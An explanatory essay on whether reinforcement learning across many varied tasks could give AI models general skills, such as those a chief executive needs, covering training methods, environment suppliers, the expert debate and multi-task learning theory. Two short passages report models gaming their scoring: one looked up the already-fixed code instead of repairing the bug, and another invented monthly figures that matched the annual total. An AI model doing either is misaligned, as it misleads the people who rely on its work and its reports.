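# Can Training on Many Related Tasks Produce General Cognitive Skills?

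## How AI models are trained, and why some jobs are hard to train for

Transfer is the effect that training on one task has on performance in another. It can be positive, as when a Spanish speaker picks up Italian quickly, zero, or negative, as when a driver moves to a country where people drive on the other side of the road. Psychologists have studied transfer in people for more than a century. It now matters commercially to companies that develop AI models, because they have good methods for training a model on any task that it can attempt thousands of times and that a program can score, but many demanding jobs meet neither condition. In running a company, for example, there are few examples to learn from, the results arrive slowly and nobody gets a second try.

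One proposal is to train a model on a wide range of related tasks it can practise, in the hope that it will develop general skills, such as planning and weighing evidence, that carry over to jobs it cannot practise. Researchers disagree about whether this will work, and their disagreement depends on details of how training works, so this section explains those first.

### Pre-training and reinforcement learning

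A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next piece of text (a word or part of a word). In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece across a very large collection of writing. Suppose the collection contains the sentence "The company cut its prices and sales rose". The model receives everything up to and including "sales" and assigns, say, a probability of 0.4 to "rose". The training program computes a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which here is 0.92. If the model had assigned 0.8, the penalty would have been 0.22. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats the process trillions of times on other pieces of text. People don't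 need to label the text, because it already contains the correct next piece.

The resulting model can continue almost any document, including computer code, contracts and company reports. But it has been trained only by predicting text, not by attempting tasks and getting feedback on whether it succeeded.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries tasks, and a training program adjusts its weights to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Between pretraining and RL, developers usually train the model to imitate worked examples, but it starts to practise in the ordinary sense only during RL. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, trace the current wave of RL training to OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers.

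Suppose a model is being trained to fix a bug in an online shop's software that refunds sales tax twice when a customer returns an item. The model works inside an environment, which is a program that sets the task, responds to the model's actions and scores the result. The model receives a copy of the software with the bug and an instruction to fix it, and it can open files, edit them and run code. When it stops, the environment runs a set of tests. Some tests failed before the repair and should now pass. The rest already passed and are run again to check that the repair hasn't broken something else. This is a verifiable task because a program can check the result. Such tasks are fairly easy to obtain. According to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, an account of the trade in training data, suppliers spend heavily on companies' old code because it records both the bugs and the engineers'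 repairs.

The developer runs the task many times, perhaps 64, each time from an identical copy of the shop's software. The attempts differ because the model draws each piece of text at random from its own probabilities. Suppose two attempts pass, scoring 1 each, and 62 fail, scoring 0. The average score is about 0.03. In a common family of methods, the training program subtracts this average from each score, which leaves each success with +0.97 and each failure with −0.03. It then changes the weights to make everything the model wrote in the two successful attempts more probable, in proportion to 0.97, and everything it wrote in the others very slightly less probable. GRPO, a widely used method of this type, also rescales the differences by their spread. If all 64 attempts fail or all 64 pass, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed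 therefore wanted tasks on which a model succeeds at least 2 or 3 percent of the time, and one described discarding a task once the success rate reaches about 70 percent.

The procedure is crude because it gives every action in an attempt the same score. A successful attempt may contain two hundred actions, of which five mattered and ten were mistakes. Training favors useful actions over useless ones only because the useful ones appear more often in successful attempts, and it takes many attempts for that difference to show.

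Scoring can also go wrong. Barber and Denain's interviewees said their main worry about quality was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. In one example, a model looked up the later version of the code, in which the engineers had already fixed the bug. Plenty of useful work, such as making a good slide presentation, has no test to pass. ChinaTalk describes how a supplier may build a copy of PowerPoint for this task and hire consultants and designers to write a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader applies to each attempt. The grader is often a second language model. Rubrics let developers use a wider range of tasks, but the scores are less certain.

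### What a chief executive's job lacks

Suppose the chief executive of a firm that makes office chairs raises prices by 8 percent in March and hires a new head of sales in June. In the autumn, the firm raises money from investors who have looked at both decisions. Two years later, profits are up. No one can tell how much of the increase came from the new prices, because the new head of sales changed the discounts and a competitor closed a factory in the same period.

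A developer would need 64 copies of the firm as it stood in March, each with its own customers and rivals, and two years of waiting to get from that one pricing decision what the coding task yields in an afternoon. Turing, a company that makes training environments, lists a reset function among the features of every environment on its sales page *Structure the next generation of model reasoning*. A chair market can't be reset, so the executive makes the decision once, from a starting point that never recurs. A bad decision can also put people out of work, whereas a failed attempt at the coding task only uses a little computing time.

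The other difficulty is the horizon, meaning the number of steps or the length of time between a decision and the result used to judge it. For the coding task, the horizon is minutes or hours, and the model causes almost everything that happens in between. The price rise takes two years to judge, and other people make many decisions during that time. Someone who holds the job for ten years might make a few dozen choices of that size. Company histories alone don't make up for this shortage of examples, because they can describe what a firm did and what followed, but not what would have followed from a different price.

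A developer who wants a model to do this job can still look for adjacent tasks, which the model can practise and which are thought to use some of the same skills. Forecasting is an obvious candidate for the executive's job. The model estimates the chance that a rival will launch a product before the end of the year, and in January a program scores the estimate, for instance by squaring the gap between the probability and the outcome. A forecast of 0.8 then earns a penalty of 0.04 if the launch happens and 0.64 if it does not. Since a forecast normally does not affect the event, the program can use one outcome to score a thousand different forecasts. It cannot do the same for pricing, because a price changes the market it is tested in, and the outcome can be used to score only the price that the firm actually charged.

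In a negotiation task, two models might bargain over a supply contract. The developer would assign each possible term a value for each side in advance, and a model's score would be the total value it obtained. A budgeting task might ask a model to divide a fixed sum among departments, with a program checking the totals and a rubric for grading the reasons. A simulated firm is closest to the real job. The model could set prices, hire and borrow through forty simulated quarters in a few minutes, and the developer could restart the simulation as often as it liked. However, the simulated customers respond as the designers programmed them to, and performance may fall when a system moves from simulation to the real setting, a loss known as the sim-to-real gap.

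### Invented companies

AI developers already buy training environments, and Barber and Denain found demand moving from mathematics and coding towards office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records, and towards longer tasks. These environments are often working copies of familiar software such as Slack or Excel, and some suppliers simulate an entire fictional company.

The best-documented example is Cirrus Sleep, a fictional pillow maker that Turing created and The Atlantic reported on in December 2026. According to a summary of that report by the broadcaster WOWO, companies like it have financial records, performance reviews, internal emails, disputes and gossip. Cirrus Sleep's employees have salaries and personal lives. They also burn out and rarely take time off, which raised the question of whether a model trained there might pick up the habits of an unhealthy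 workplace.

*Introducing CEO Bench* (Weichsel, 2026) is the developer's own description of Cirrus Sleep, which has more than 1,100 files covering its first financial year, including contracts, payroll, board papers and twelve months of Slack messages. The accounts agree with the bank statements, but some records were made to disagree, as records in real firms often do. For example, the books and the sales platform give different order counts, and part of the work is knowing which to use. Finance and operations practitioners have written more than 500 tasks set in the company, some at department level and some at executive level. Turing presents the collection mainly as a test, though Weichsel says such companies are meant for both evaluating and training models.

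Grading this work takes more than checking totals. In one run, a model needed monthly customer figures that did not exist, so it made up a smooth series that added up to the correct annual number. Only the rubric criteria on sourcing caught it. The rubrics score a document, such as a reconciliation or a plan, against what experts expected to see in it. CEO Bench does not then simulate another year at Cirrus Sleep to test whether the plan succeeds, so even its executive tasks are only adjacent to the executive's job, which it still cannot reproduce. Turing intends to extend the company's records to four or five years, with downturns and changes of leadership, which would allow tasks that span more of its history.

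Other suppliers do similar work. Plato, founded in 2025, pays professionals to build simulations of their own jobs in customer support, finance, accounting and health administration. It says it checks how an agent reached a result as well as the result itself (Stanciuc, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices where AI agents learn*, 2026). Stanciuc also reports that micro1, another training company, plans to spend $1 billion on company data for practice environments. Mercor, which began as a hiring platform, bought the environment builder Deeptune in July 2026 (Riley, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, 2026). In November it raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation (PYMNTS, *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform*, 2026).

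Nobody has published a reliable total for spending on environments. Prices are better known. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted $200 to $2,000 for a single task and up to about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack, with exclusive rights costing four or five times as much. For the buyers' budgets there are only fragments:

- Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, according to a September 2025 report in The Information that Barber and Denain cite. An undated estimate by an investment firm, Wing VC, in *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, is far lower: tens of millions of dollars a year on environments for coding and computer use, with fast growth expected into 2026.
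- Fleet, which sells copies of business software, went from $1 million in annualised revenue in 2025 to $60 million in April 2026, by the estimate of the research firm Sacra. That figure multiplies one quarter by four.
- The six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, but EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) points out that this covers training data of every sort and that no separate figure for environments exists.

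Computing costs far more than environments. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, even $1 billion a year on environments would equal about a fortieth of its computing bill.

### Measuring transfer

Developers spend money in the hope that practice on some tasks will improve a model's performance on others. The usual way to measure whether it does is to test the model on a held-out task, which is one the developer kept out of training.

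A held-out task can be a new instance of a kind the model was trained on, or it can be a wholly new kind of task. Suppose a developer has a copy of Excel with 300 tasks, trains a model on 250 of them and tests it on the other 50. Those 50 are new instances of a trained kind, because they use the same program and similar requests and graders. Negotiating a supply contract would be a wholly new kind of task for that model. Researchers may describe success on either kind as success on unseen tasks, but only success at the negotiation would be much evidence that a model could be trained to do a chief executive's job.

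New kinds of task also differ in how closely they resemble the trained ones. Near transfer is transfer to tasks that closely resemble the trained ones, such as from Excel to another spreadsheet program. Far transfer is transfer to tasks that share little with them on the surface, such as from spreadsheets to negotiation. Tasks that look different may still require the same underlying skill, and the proposal to train on many related tasks depends on such shared skills existing. No agreed line separates near from far transfer, so it is safer to name the two tasks than to rely on the label.

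A simple number helps in comparing experiments. The transfer ratio is the gain on a held-out kind of task divided by the gain on the trained tasks:

transfer ratio = (gain on held-out kind) ÷ (gain on trained tasks)

If training raises a model's score from 40 to 60 on the tasks it practised, and from 30 to 32 on a kind of task it never practised, the ratio is 2 ÷ 20, or 0.1. A ratio of 1 would mean that both scores rose by the same amount. If the score on the unpractised kind fell from 30 to 28 instead, the ratio would be −0.1.

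The ratio is easy to misread. A two-point gain on one test may not represent the same improvement as a two-point gain on another, and a model that already scores 97 has little room to gain. Small gains may also be noise. On a test of 200 separate questions, a model that gets 30 percent right has a standard error of about 3 points, so a rise from 30 to 32 could easily be chance. When the gain on the trained tasks is tiny, the ratio can take almost any value.

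One ratio from one experiment is weak evidence about the value of variety. To measure that value, researchers have to vary the number of kinds of task while keeping the total amount of training the same. They can then test whether practising more kinds of task raises a model's score on kinds it never practised. If it does, they can measure how large that gain is compared with the gain on the trained tasks, and how much of it remains as the held-out tasks become less like the trained ones and lengthen from minutes towards years.

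## The argument for training on many related tasks, and the objections

Nobody can give a model thousands of attempts at running the same company, so the case for wide training relies on skills that a model can pick up elsewhere. Several people have defended parts of this case. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Running a company uses component skills, such as estimating the chance of an event or noticing that a plan has gone wrong, which a model can practise in other tasks.
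2. With enough variety in the practice tasks, general skills become cheaper for a model to learn than a separate trick for each kind of task.
3. Text prediction already worked this way. Models that learned to predict a wide range of writing could then do things that nobody had trained them to do.
4. RL on a wide enough range of tasks will produce general skills too.

If all four hold, a model could be good at a chief executive's job without ever having practised it.

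Training on many related tasks can favour general skills because RL strengthens whatever appears more often in successful attempts than in failed ones. Suppose a model practises fixing bugs, drawing up budgets and negotiating supply contracts. Rereading the instructions before finishing helps with all three, so successes of every kind strengthen that habit, whereas knowing which file usually contains the bug helps only with bugs. A model can score well on three kinds of task by learning three sets of tricks. With three thousand kinds, it has far more tricks to learn, and far more tasks strengthen the shared habit. But a model that gets enough attempts at each task may still learn three thousand sets of tricks instead.

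The argument also requires that running a company consist mostly of skills used in other work, and that the model combine those skills without being told which one a situation calls for. A good forecaster who is also a good negotiator may still be a poor chief executive.

### A dispute about AI chief executives in 2022

Part of the argument appeared in passing in November 2022, in a discussion of whether AI systems might escape human control. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued that AI would be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive. People can judge a bridge design or a piece of software on its own merits, but they can't judge a company's strategy with confidence until the company has tried it.

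One of their reasons was the difficulty of training over long horizons. If every step carries some chance of a mistake that ruins the attempt, the chance of reaching a useful result shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. If that risk were 1 percent per step, for example, about 37 percent of attempts would get through 100 steps, and about 4 in 100,000 would get through 1,000. A company also can't return to an earlier point and try a different decision, as a chess program can with its moves.

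Barak and Edelman also give a reason that would apply even to a perfectly trained model. They compare strategy with weather forecasting, where elaborate methods beat simple ones a few days ahead but lose their advantage in longer-range forecasts. If business is similarly unpredictable, planning skills might transfer to the executive's job but make little difference there.

In the comments under the essay, one reader described an AI system that had learned about software, servers and users entirely from quick feedback but also had some understanding of the whole business. A second reader asked how training on short time scales could teach a system long-term planning. The first replied that language models train only on predicting the next word, yet already have a reasonable understanding of the world's long-term dynamics, which would probably keep improving even if the training horizon stayed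 the same. The second reader still objected that there would never be enough data for long-range prediction of complicated real systems.

The reply anticipates the later argument, since it treats a long-horizon skill as a by-product of practice on tasks with a very short horizon. But understanding how businesses develop is different from being able to run a business. A model can learn from company histories that price wars tend to hurt everyone involved without learning how to avoid one.

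In the same thread, Barak and Edelman disagree with the commenter about whether executive skill is general even in people. They cite Swedish army test scores, on which the chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees averaged about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.2 for doctors. They take this as a sign that raw cognitive ability matters less in jobs with long horizons. They also doubt that talent for leadership transfers as well as talent for chess or mathematics does, and mention Steve Jobs, who succeeded at Apple and failed at NeXT. The commenter considers the test scores very weak evidence, and argues that executives' high pay and their ability to carry skills from one company to another suggest that cognitive ability has large effects. Jobs's career alone can't settle the question, but if executive skill did not transfer between two computer companies,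 there would be little reason to expect training on spreadsheet tasks to produce it.

### From text prediction to thousands of environments

In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), writing for Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, predict that training across thousands of varied environments will produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks. They compare this to GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that could take on many tasks after seeing a few examples in its input, where earlier models had needed further training for each one. They think RL is still at the earlier stage, because developers train models in a small number of specialised environments and the resulting abilities deteriorate quickly outside them.

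Barnett and colleagues also estimate how much practice this would take. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years of continuous work at five minutes each. Its RL stage used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Developers of the most advanced models use about a thousand times as many for pre-training. If they used that many for RL, and the model repeated each task as often as R1 did, they would need about 6,000 years' worth of tasks. Barnett and colleagues settle on 10,000 years as the right order of magnitude, roughly the labour they say went into the video game *GTA V*.

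Barnett and colleagues propose getting this many tasks from existing software. The model receives a detailed specification and has to write a program that behaves exactly like the original, which makes scoring straightforward. They expect this to teach it to follow long instructions precisely, notice its own earlier mistakes and keep working through projects that would take people months, all of which a chief executive also needs to do. However, even ten thousand of these tasks would all be software projects, so they would be more numerous than varied. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the method would be enough. They write that even sophisticated AI programmers won't necessarily be competent at high-level management, or at planning outside narrow areas of software, and they present the method as a bridge to whatever comes next.

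Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects more from wide training. In the February 2026 podcast *We are near the end of the exponential*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him why companies were building environments to teach models to use Slack if models would soon be able to learn such things for themselves. Amodei said he could speak only for Anthropic, which wanted a wide range of data so that models would generalise, rather than to cover each skill. He compared this with pre-training, in which GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of literary text and generalised poorly, and generalisation came only with GPT-2, which learned from a broad sample of the web. He thinks RL is on the same path, having moved from mathematics contests to code and now to many other tasks.

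Amodei also told Patel that scores on mathematics contests and a wide variety of other tasks rise steadily with the logarithm of RL training time. That is evidence that models improve at the tasks they practise, which few people dispute. His claim that Anthropic already sees substantial transfer from tasks a program can check to tasks it can't is more relevant, but he did not quantify it in that answer.

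He was less sure about work that is hard to verify. He gave a 90 percent chance that within ten years AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center", and said the little doubt he had on long timescales was about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Running a company probably belongs in that group. If he is wrong, he expects that many skills will still carry over from verifiable tasks but some gaps will remain.

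### Teaching skills one at a time

Patel's question to Amodei came from an objection he had published two months earlier in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025). He argues that developers' spending on environments suggests their models generalise poorly, since people can start work without first practising on every piece of software they might need. In his view, if models will soon learn on the job as people do, there is no point in teaching them Excel beforehand, and if they won't, AI that can do most human work isn't close.

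One reply is that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy of the model learn it separately for every customer. Patel accepts this for common tools such as web browsers, but thinks its supporters underestimate how much of a job is specific to one workplace. He describes a dinner where a biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel argues that another laboratory will prepare its slides differently, and that employers value people partly because nobody has to build a training programme for each such task. At the chair firm from the previous section, a similar task might be judging which supplier's promised delivery dates to believe.

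Another reply is that RL only needs to produce an automated AI researcher good enough to invent a better way of learning. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that human researchers have failed to solve for decades. He adds that developers are paying to teach models to make good PowerPoint slides, a skill such a researcher wouldn't need.

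Amodei says the environments are there to provide variety, which is consistent with the same spending. A developer could buy a copy of Slack to train on whether it hoped for general skills or had given up on them. Only tests on office software held out of training could show which view is right.

### Too much practice for one contest

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, used an analogy to explain models' poor generalisation in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. One student practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solving every available problem and memorising every technique. Another practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel said the second would have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. He said that models resemble the first student, but to a greater degree,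 because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

Sutskever suspects that developers also choose environments based on the tests they want a new model to do well on. Combined with weak generalisation, this could explain why models do well on hard tests but make strange mistakes in use. In his example, a model asked to fix a bug introduces a second one and, when told about that, brings back the first.

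By itself, the analogy is an objection to narrow practice. The first student spent 10,000 hours on one contest, while the proposal is to spread practice over thousands of kinds of task. Patel similarly suggested in the interview that developers might respond by widening the range of environments. The alternative he described is to find a method that learns more from each environment. Sutskever thinks that models generalise dramatically worse than people. If he is right, variety alone may not help much, because a model that learns little from each task beyond how to do it could practise a thousand kinds and gain only a separate skill for each.

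Patel also asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours. Sutskever answered that some people have an "it" factor, so the analogy doesn't explain where generality comes from. Patel then suggested that pre-training might be like getting 10,000 hours of practice without extra effort, because the text already contains examples of almost everything. If so, language models may seem general mainly because their training covered so much, which would make them a weaker precedent for wide RL than they appear. Sutskever said it is very hard to work out how a model relies on its pre-training data.

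RL also requires developers to choose which environments to build, so the range is limited to what they think of and can afford. In pre-training, they could use nearly all the text they had without choosing which abilities it should teach. In December 2025 Patel also pointed out that RL had no publicly known trend as clear as the one for pre-training. He cited Toby Ord's estimate, based on OpenAI's published charts, that matching the improvement from one GPT generation to the next would take about a million times more RL computing. That estimate is about progress in general and doesn't measure how much of it would transfer.

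### Work that can't be replayed

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel argues that a training task has to be "grindable" as well as verifiable, meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel from identical starting points. He uses this to explain why models had improved more slowly at operating computers than at coding. A program can easily check whether an Amazon order went through, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents trying the same checkout. Developers can use copies of websites instead, but nobody can build a faithful copy of an election, a court case or a new business.

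Defenders of wide training can accept nearly all of this, because their proposal is meant to get around the problem. They hope that a model that has practised in enough replayable environments will become good at planning and at learning from new information. Patel, who describes this hope fairly, gives the example of a model that could enter Texas politics in 1948 and give better advice on winning a Senate seat than Lyndon Johnson. He says that whether training transfers that far is an open empirical question.

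His evidence that practice over short horizons doesn't carry over to long ones is weak. He infers that it may not from Amodei's remark that a model trained on short inputs may get worse when users give it long ones, but he admits he may be reading too much into it. Amodei was talking about the length of a model's input, and a decision that takes two years to judge need not involve much text. Experiments on horizon length test the inference more directly.

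Sutskever discussed value functions as a possible remedy for long waits. A value function estimates, partway through an attempt, how well the attempt is going. A chess player who loses a piece for nothing knows that something went wrong before the game ends. Similarly, a model running the chair firm might learn from a run of cancelled orders in April that the March price rise was a mistake, long before the annual accounts. Patel replied that the developers of DeepSeek-R1 had described difficulties in learning such estimates, and Sutskever said he expected researchers to overcome them. Even so, the model would need some way to acquire a value function for business, and early signs can mislead, since some firms lose customers after a price rise but make more money.

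### Learning on the job

Patel would rather models kept learning after release, from the work people give them. He estimates that developers use 30 to 50 percent of their computing power to run models for users, and considers it a waste that this work does almost nothing to improve the models. He compares a current model to a brilliant graduate student who receives more and more case studies but has never been allowed to take an internship. Only real work shows what happens inside a particular organisation and which mistakes the model tends to make there.

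The two sides disagree about where this learning should be stored. A model in use can already learn from its current input, but Patel thinks the lessons must eventually change its weights, because a store of past inputs can't keep growing with every new user. He also thinks compressing experience into weights helps a model generalise. According to Patel, defenders of wide training reply that a large enough input would suffice. They argue that if a new employee takes six months to become useful, the model could keep six months of experience in its input.

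In their essay, Barak and Edelman estimate that an average worker reads and hears about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a day, or about 2 million a year. Six months would be about 1 million tokens, the length Amodei gave for a long input. The estimate leaves out everything the worker sees and does, so the real requirement is larger, but the size of the input doesn't look like a decisive obstacle. It is much less clear whether a model can use a million tokens as well as an employee uses six months of experience.

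Barak and Edelman drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures. They expected future models to train on about a trillion tokens. A worker who reads and hears 2 million tokens a year would need half a million years to take in that many (the essay has 5 million years, apparently a slip). They thought a model's experience at work would be too small by comparison to change its fundamental abilities. Their argument assumes that a model learns about as much from each token at work as it does from each token in training. Patel's case depends on future models learning far more from each example than current ones do, and in December 2025 he expected human-level learning to be another five to ten years away.

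Learning on the job would not let an executive retry a decision either. A model deployed in a thousand firms could encounter a thousand pricing decisions, but each would have a different starting point, and the firms would have to agree to share the results.

### A trained network and a learning algorithm

Some of this disagreement arises because people use "generalise" for two different things. In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, distinguishes trained networks from learning algorithms. A trained network is the set of weights that training produces, and a learning algorithm is the procedure that turns experience into skill. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero used the same learning algorithm to master both games. Forethought concludes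 that trained networks generalise badly and learning algorithms generalise very well.

Forethought has a different plan from wide training. It expects AI systems to do AI research inside data centres until they find an algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. That algorithm could then learn jobs from records of people doing them. If a thousand people in one occupation recorded their work for four months, they would supply more than 300 years of experience. To learn skills specific to a single role, the system would have to follow the one person who holds it, like an apprentice. Forethought describes transfer from current RL as still fairly limited, so its argument doesn't support buying more environments.

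The distinction matters for wide training because a network can contain a learning algorithm. In-context learning means learning from information in the current input, with no change to the weights. Amodei recalled giving an early language model a list of house sizes and prices and seeing it continue the pattern, in effect fitting a line to numbers it had never seen. Its fixed weights held a procedure for learning from new figures.

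Whether RL strengthens such a procedure probably depends on the environments. If Excel works the same way in every attempt, the model can store its menus in the weights and has nothing to learn during the attempt. If every attempt instead uses unfamiliar software with different rules, stored menus are useless. The model then succeeds mainly when it works out the rules as it goes, so training strengthens whatever it did to work them out. A model trained this way wouldn't know in advance how the chair firm's customers respond to an 8 percent price rise, but it might look at past orders, try the new price in one region and change course if sales fell.

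This also suggests an answer to Patel's dilemma about teaching skills beforehand. He treats practice in environments and learning on the job as alternatives, but practice in sufficiently varied environments might teach a model to learn on the job. Forethought's argument doesn't establish that it would. Forethought lists in-context learning as one of four routes to learning as efficiently as people do, alongside better training algorithms, synthetic data and entirely new approaches, and expects that it will need models that can store their thoughts in a richer form than words.

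### What would count against each premise

All four premises are empirical, though the claim about shared skills could easily become true by definition. If researchers decide that two tasks share a skill only after finding that practice on one helped with the other, no result can contradict the claim. To test it, they have to name the skill and predict the transfer before they run the experiment.

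| Premise | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Running a company shares component skills with tasks a model can practise | Models or people improve greatly at forecasting, negotiation and simulated management, but make no better decisions in real firms |
| Variety makes general skills cheaper to learn than separate tricks | With the total amount of training held constant, adding more kinds of task does not raise scores on kinds the model never practised |
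| Text prediction already worked this way | Language models succeed only where their training text contained close equivalents of the task, and fail when researchers remove those equivalents |
| Wide RL will produce general skills too | As the range of environments grows, scores rise on trained kinds of task, but transfer ratios for dissimilar or much longer tasks stay near zero, and models get no better at learning unfamiliar rules within an attempt |

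A disappointing result from a few dozen environments would be weak evidence against the idea, because defenders could say that the range of tasks was still too narrow, as it was for GPT-1. That explanation would be much harder to defend if a model practised 10,000 years' worth of varied tasks, the amount in Barnett and colleagues' estimate, and still adapted poorly to new ones.

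## Mathematical theory and toy models of learning from many tasks

Since 2000, researchers have been proving mathematical versions of the premise that variety makes general skills easier to learn than separate tricks. The learners in these proofs are much simpler than a language model. In most of the proofs, a task means predicting a number or a label from a list of measurements, and the learner makes no decisions and doesn't wait two years for results. But a proof must state the conditions under which practice on many tasks helps with a new one, which the informal argument leaves vague.

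### Tasks from a common source

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) assumes that a source produces learning tasks at random. In handwriting recognition, for example, one task might be to tell the letter A from all other characters, and another to do the same for B. The learner gets n tasks from the source and m examples of each. It looks for a restricted set of candidate rules that contains a good one for every training task. When a new task arrives, it then has far fewer rules to consider. Baxter proved that if n and m are large enough, a set of rules that works for the training tasks will also work, on average, for new tasks from the same source.

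In Baxter's main application, a neural network turns the raw input into k features, using W weights that all n tasks share, and each task combines the features in its own way. The number of examples that suffices for each task then grows in proportion to k + W/n. Suppose there are 10 features and 50,000 shared weights, and ignore constant factors. With only one task, the learner would need about 50,000 examples. With 1,000 tasks, it would need about 60 examples of each. Once the network has good features, a new task needs only about 10 examples. However, the guarantee for new tasks also requires the number of training tasks to grow in proportion to W, so 1,000 might not be enough.

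Because the guarantee is an average, the learner may still do badly on some tasks. If its average error is 5 percent, up to one new task in ten could have an error of 50 percent or more. The guarantee also covers only tasks from the same source as the training tasks. In an experiment Baxter describes, a program learned a measure of similarity from 400 Japanese characters and then used it to learn 2,600 others, which is near transfer. If a developer builds environments for spreadsheets, forecasting and negotiation, the theorem applies to a chief executive's job only if the source of those environments could also have produced that job.

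### Two parts of the error

If we assume only that tasks are random draws from a source, extra examples of each training task may not help with a new one. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* that part of the error then shrinks only as the number of tasks grows. To make use of all the data, they and other researchers added assumptions about how the tasks are related.

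Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, assume that every task has two stages. A shared stage turns the input into a short list of features, and a stage particular to the task turns the features into an answer. The learner works out the shared stage from the training tasks, keeps it fixed, and fits only the particular stage to the new task. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its excess error on the new task (how much worse it does than the best possible predictor) is at most about

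(1/ν) × √[(S + t × P) ÷ (n × t)] + √(P ÷ m)

where:

- t is the number of training tasks, n is the number of examples of each, and m is the number of examples of the new task;
- S is the complexity of the shared stage, roughly how many numbers the learner has to work out to specify it;
- P is the complexity of the stage particular to one task, measured in the same way;
- ν (the Greek letter nu) measures how diverse the training tasks are.

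The first term is the error from learning the shared stage. It falls as training data accumulate, but adding tasks with few examples each can reduce it only so far, because the learner must also fit each task's own stage. The second term is the error from learning the new task's own stage, and only examples of that task reduce it. A learner that ignored the training tasks would have to learn both stages from the m new examples, with an error of about √[(S + P) ÷ m]. When S is much larger than P, as it usually is in a neural network, learning the shared stage from the training tasks greatly reduces the error.

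The diversity measure ν compares how much a small mistake in the shared stage raises the learner's average error on the training tasks with how much it raises error on a new task. If ν is 0.1, the increase on the new task can be up to ten times the average increase on the training tasks. Similar training tasks produce a small ν, because a mistake can barely affect error on any of them and still greatly raise it on a task that uses the features differently.

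### A thousand measurements and ten directions

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 measurements of each of 100 firms that raised their prices, and wants to predict how each firm's profits changed. If the outcome is a weighted sum of the measurements plus noise, the analyst has 100 equations for 1,000 unknown weights. Infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly but give different predictions for the next firm. A common remedy is to choose the smallest weights that fit. If the measurements are independent and equally variable, this explains on average only about a tenth of the predictable variation in profit changes, even without noise.

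Now suppose that only ten combinations of the measurements matter. Each combination is a direction in the space of measurements, such as a "financial strain" score that adds up debt, unpaid invoices and late payments with fixed weights. An analyst who knows the ten directions can replace each firm's 1,000 measurements with ten scores, which leaves only ten weights to estimate from 100 cases. The excess squared error is then about 10/100, or a tenth of the noise variance. For learning from scratch, it is 1,000/100, or ten times the noise variance, which is too large for useful predictions.

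The analyst can learn the directions from other tasks that use them, such as predicting late payments or staff departures. Ten directions with 1,000 weights each make 10,000 numbers. For this linear case, Du and colleagues proved that the excess error is of the order of

(1,000 × 10) ÷ (n × t) + 10 ÷ m

times the noise variance. With 100 training tasks and 10,000 cases of each, the cost of learning the directions is 10,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.01. The total is 0.11, almost as good as knowing the directions from the start. The training tasks need plenty of data for this to work. In a similar linear example, Tripuraneni and colleagues require more cases of each training task than there are measurements.

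### An eleventh direction

Suppose the effect of a price rise also depends on customer loyalty, an eleventh combination of the measurements that is uncorrelated with the other ten and that no training task used. The excess error then gains a third part, equal to the variation that loyalty causes. If loyalty accounts for 40 percent of the predictable variation in profits, the ten scores can explain at most the other 60 percent.

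More training tasks of the same kind don't reduce this error. A million of them would make the error from learning the ten directions almost zero, but they all give loyalty a weight of zero, so their data contain no information about how to measure it. More cases of price rises don't help either if the analyst uses only the ten scores. Without that restriction, the analyst has to find the missing direction among 990 others with 100 cases, which is nearly the original problem. The general bound gives no guarantee here because ν is zero. A single training task that depended on loyalty, with enough cases, would help more than any number of tasks that don't.

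Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, found the same limit in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Their models learn each task in context, from worked examples in the input. For a simplified one-layer transformer, they proved that, with enough examples, the excess error vanishes on any mixture of the trained directions, even mixtures absent from training. For tasks tilted away from the trained directions by an angle θ, an error of q sin²θ remains however long the input is, where q is the number of trained directions. If q is 10, a tilt of 30 degrees leaves an error of 2.5, and a tilt of 90 degrees leaves 10, the same as always guessing zero. Small versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, followed the same pattern.

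### New combinations of old steps

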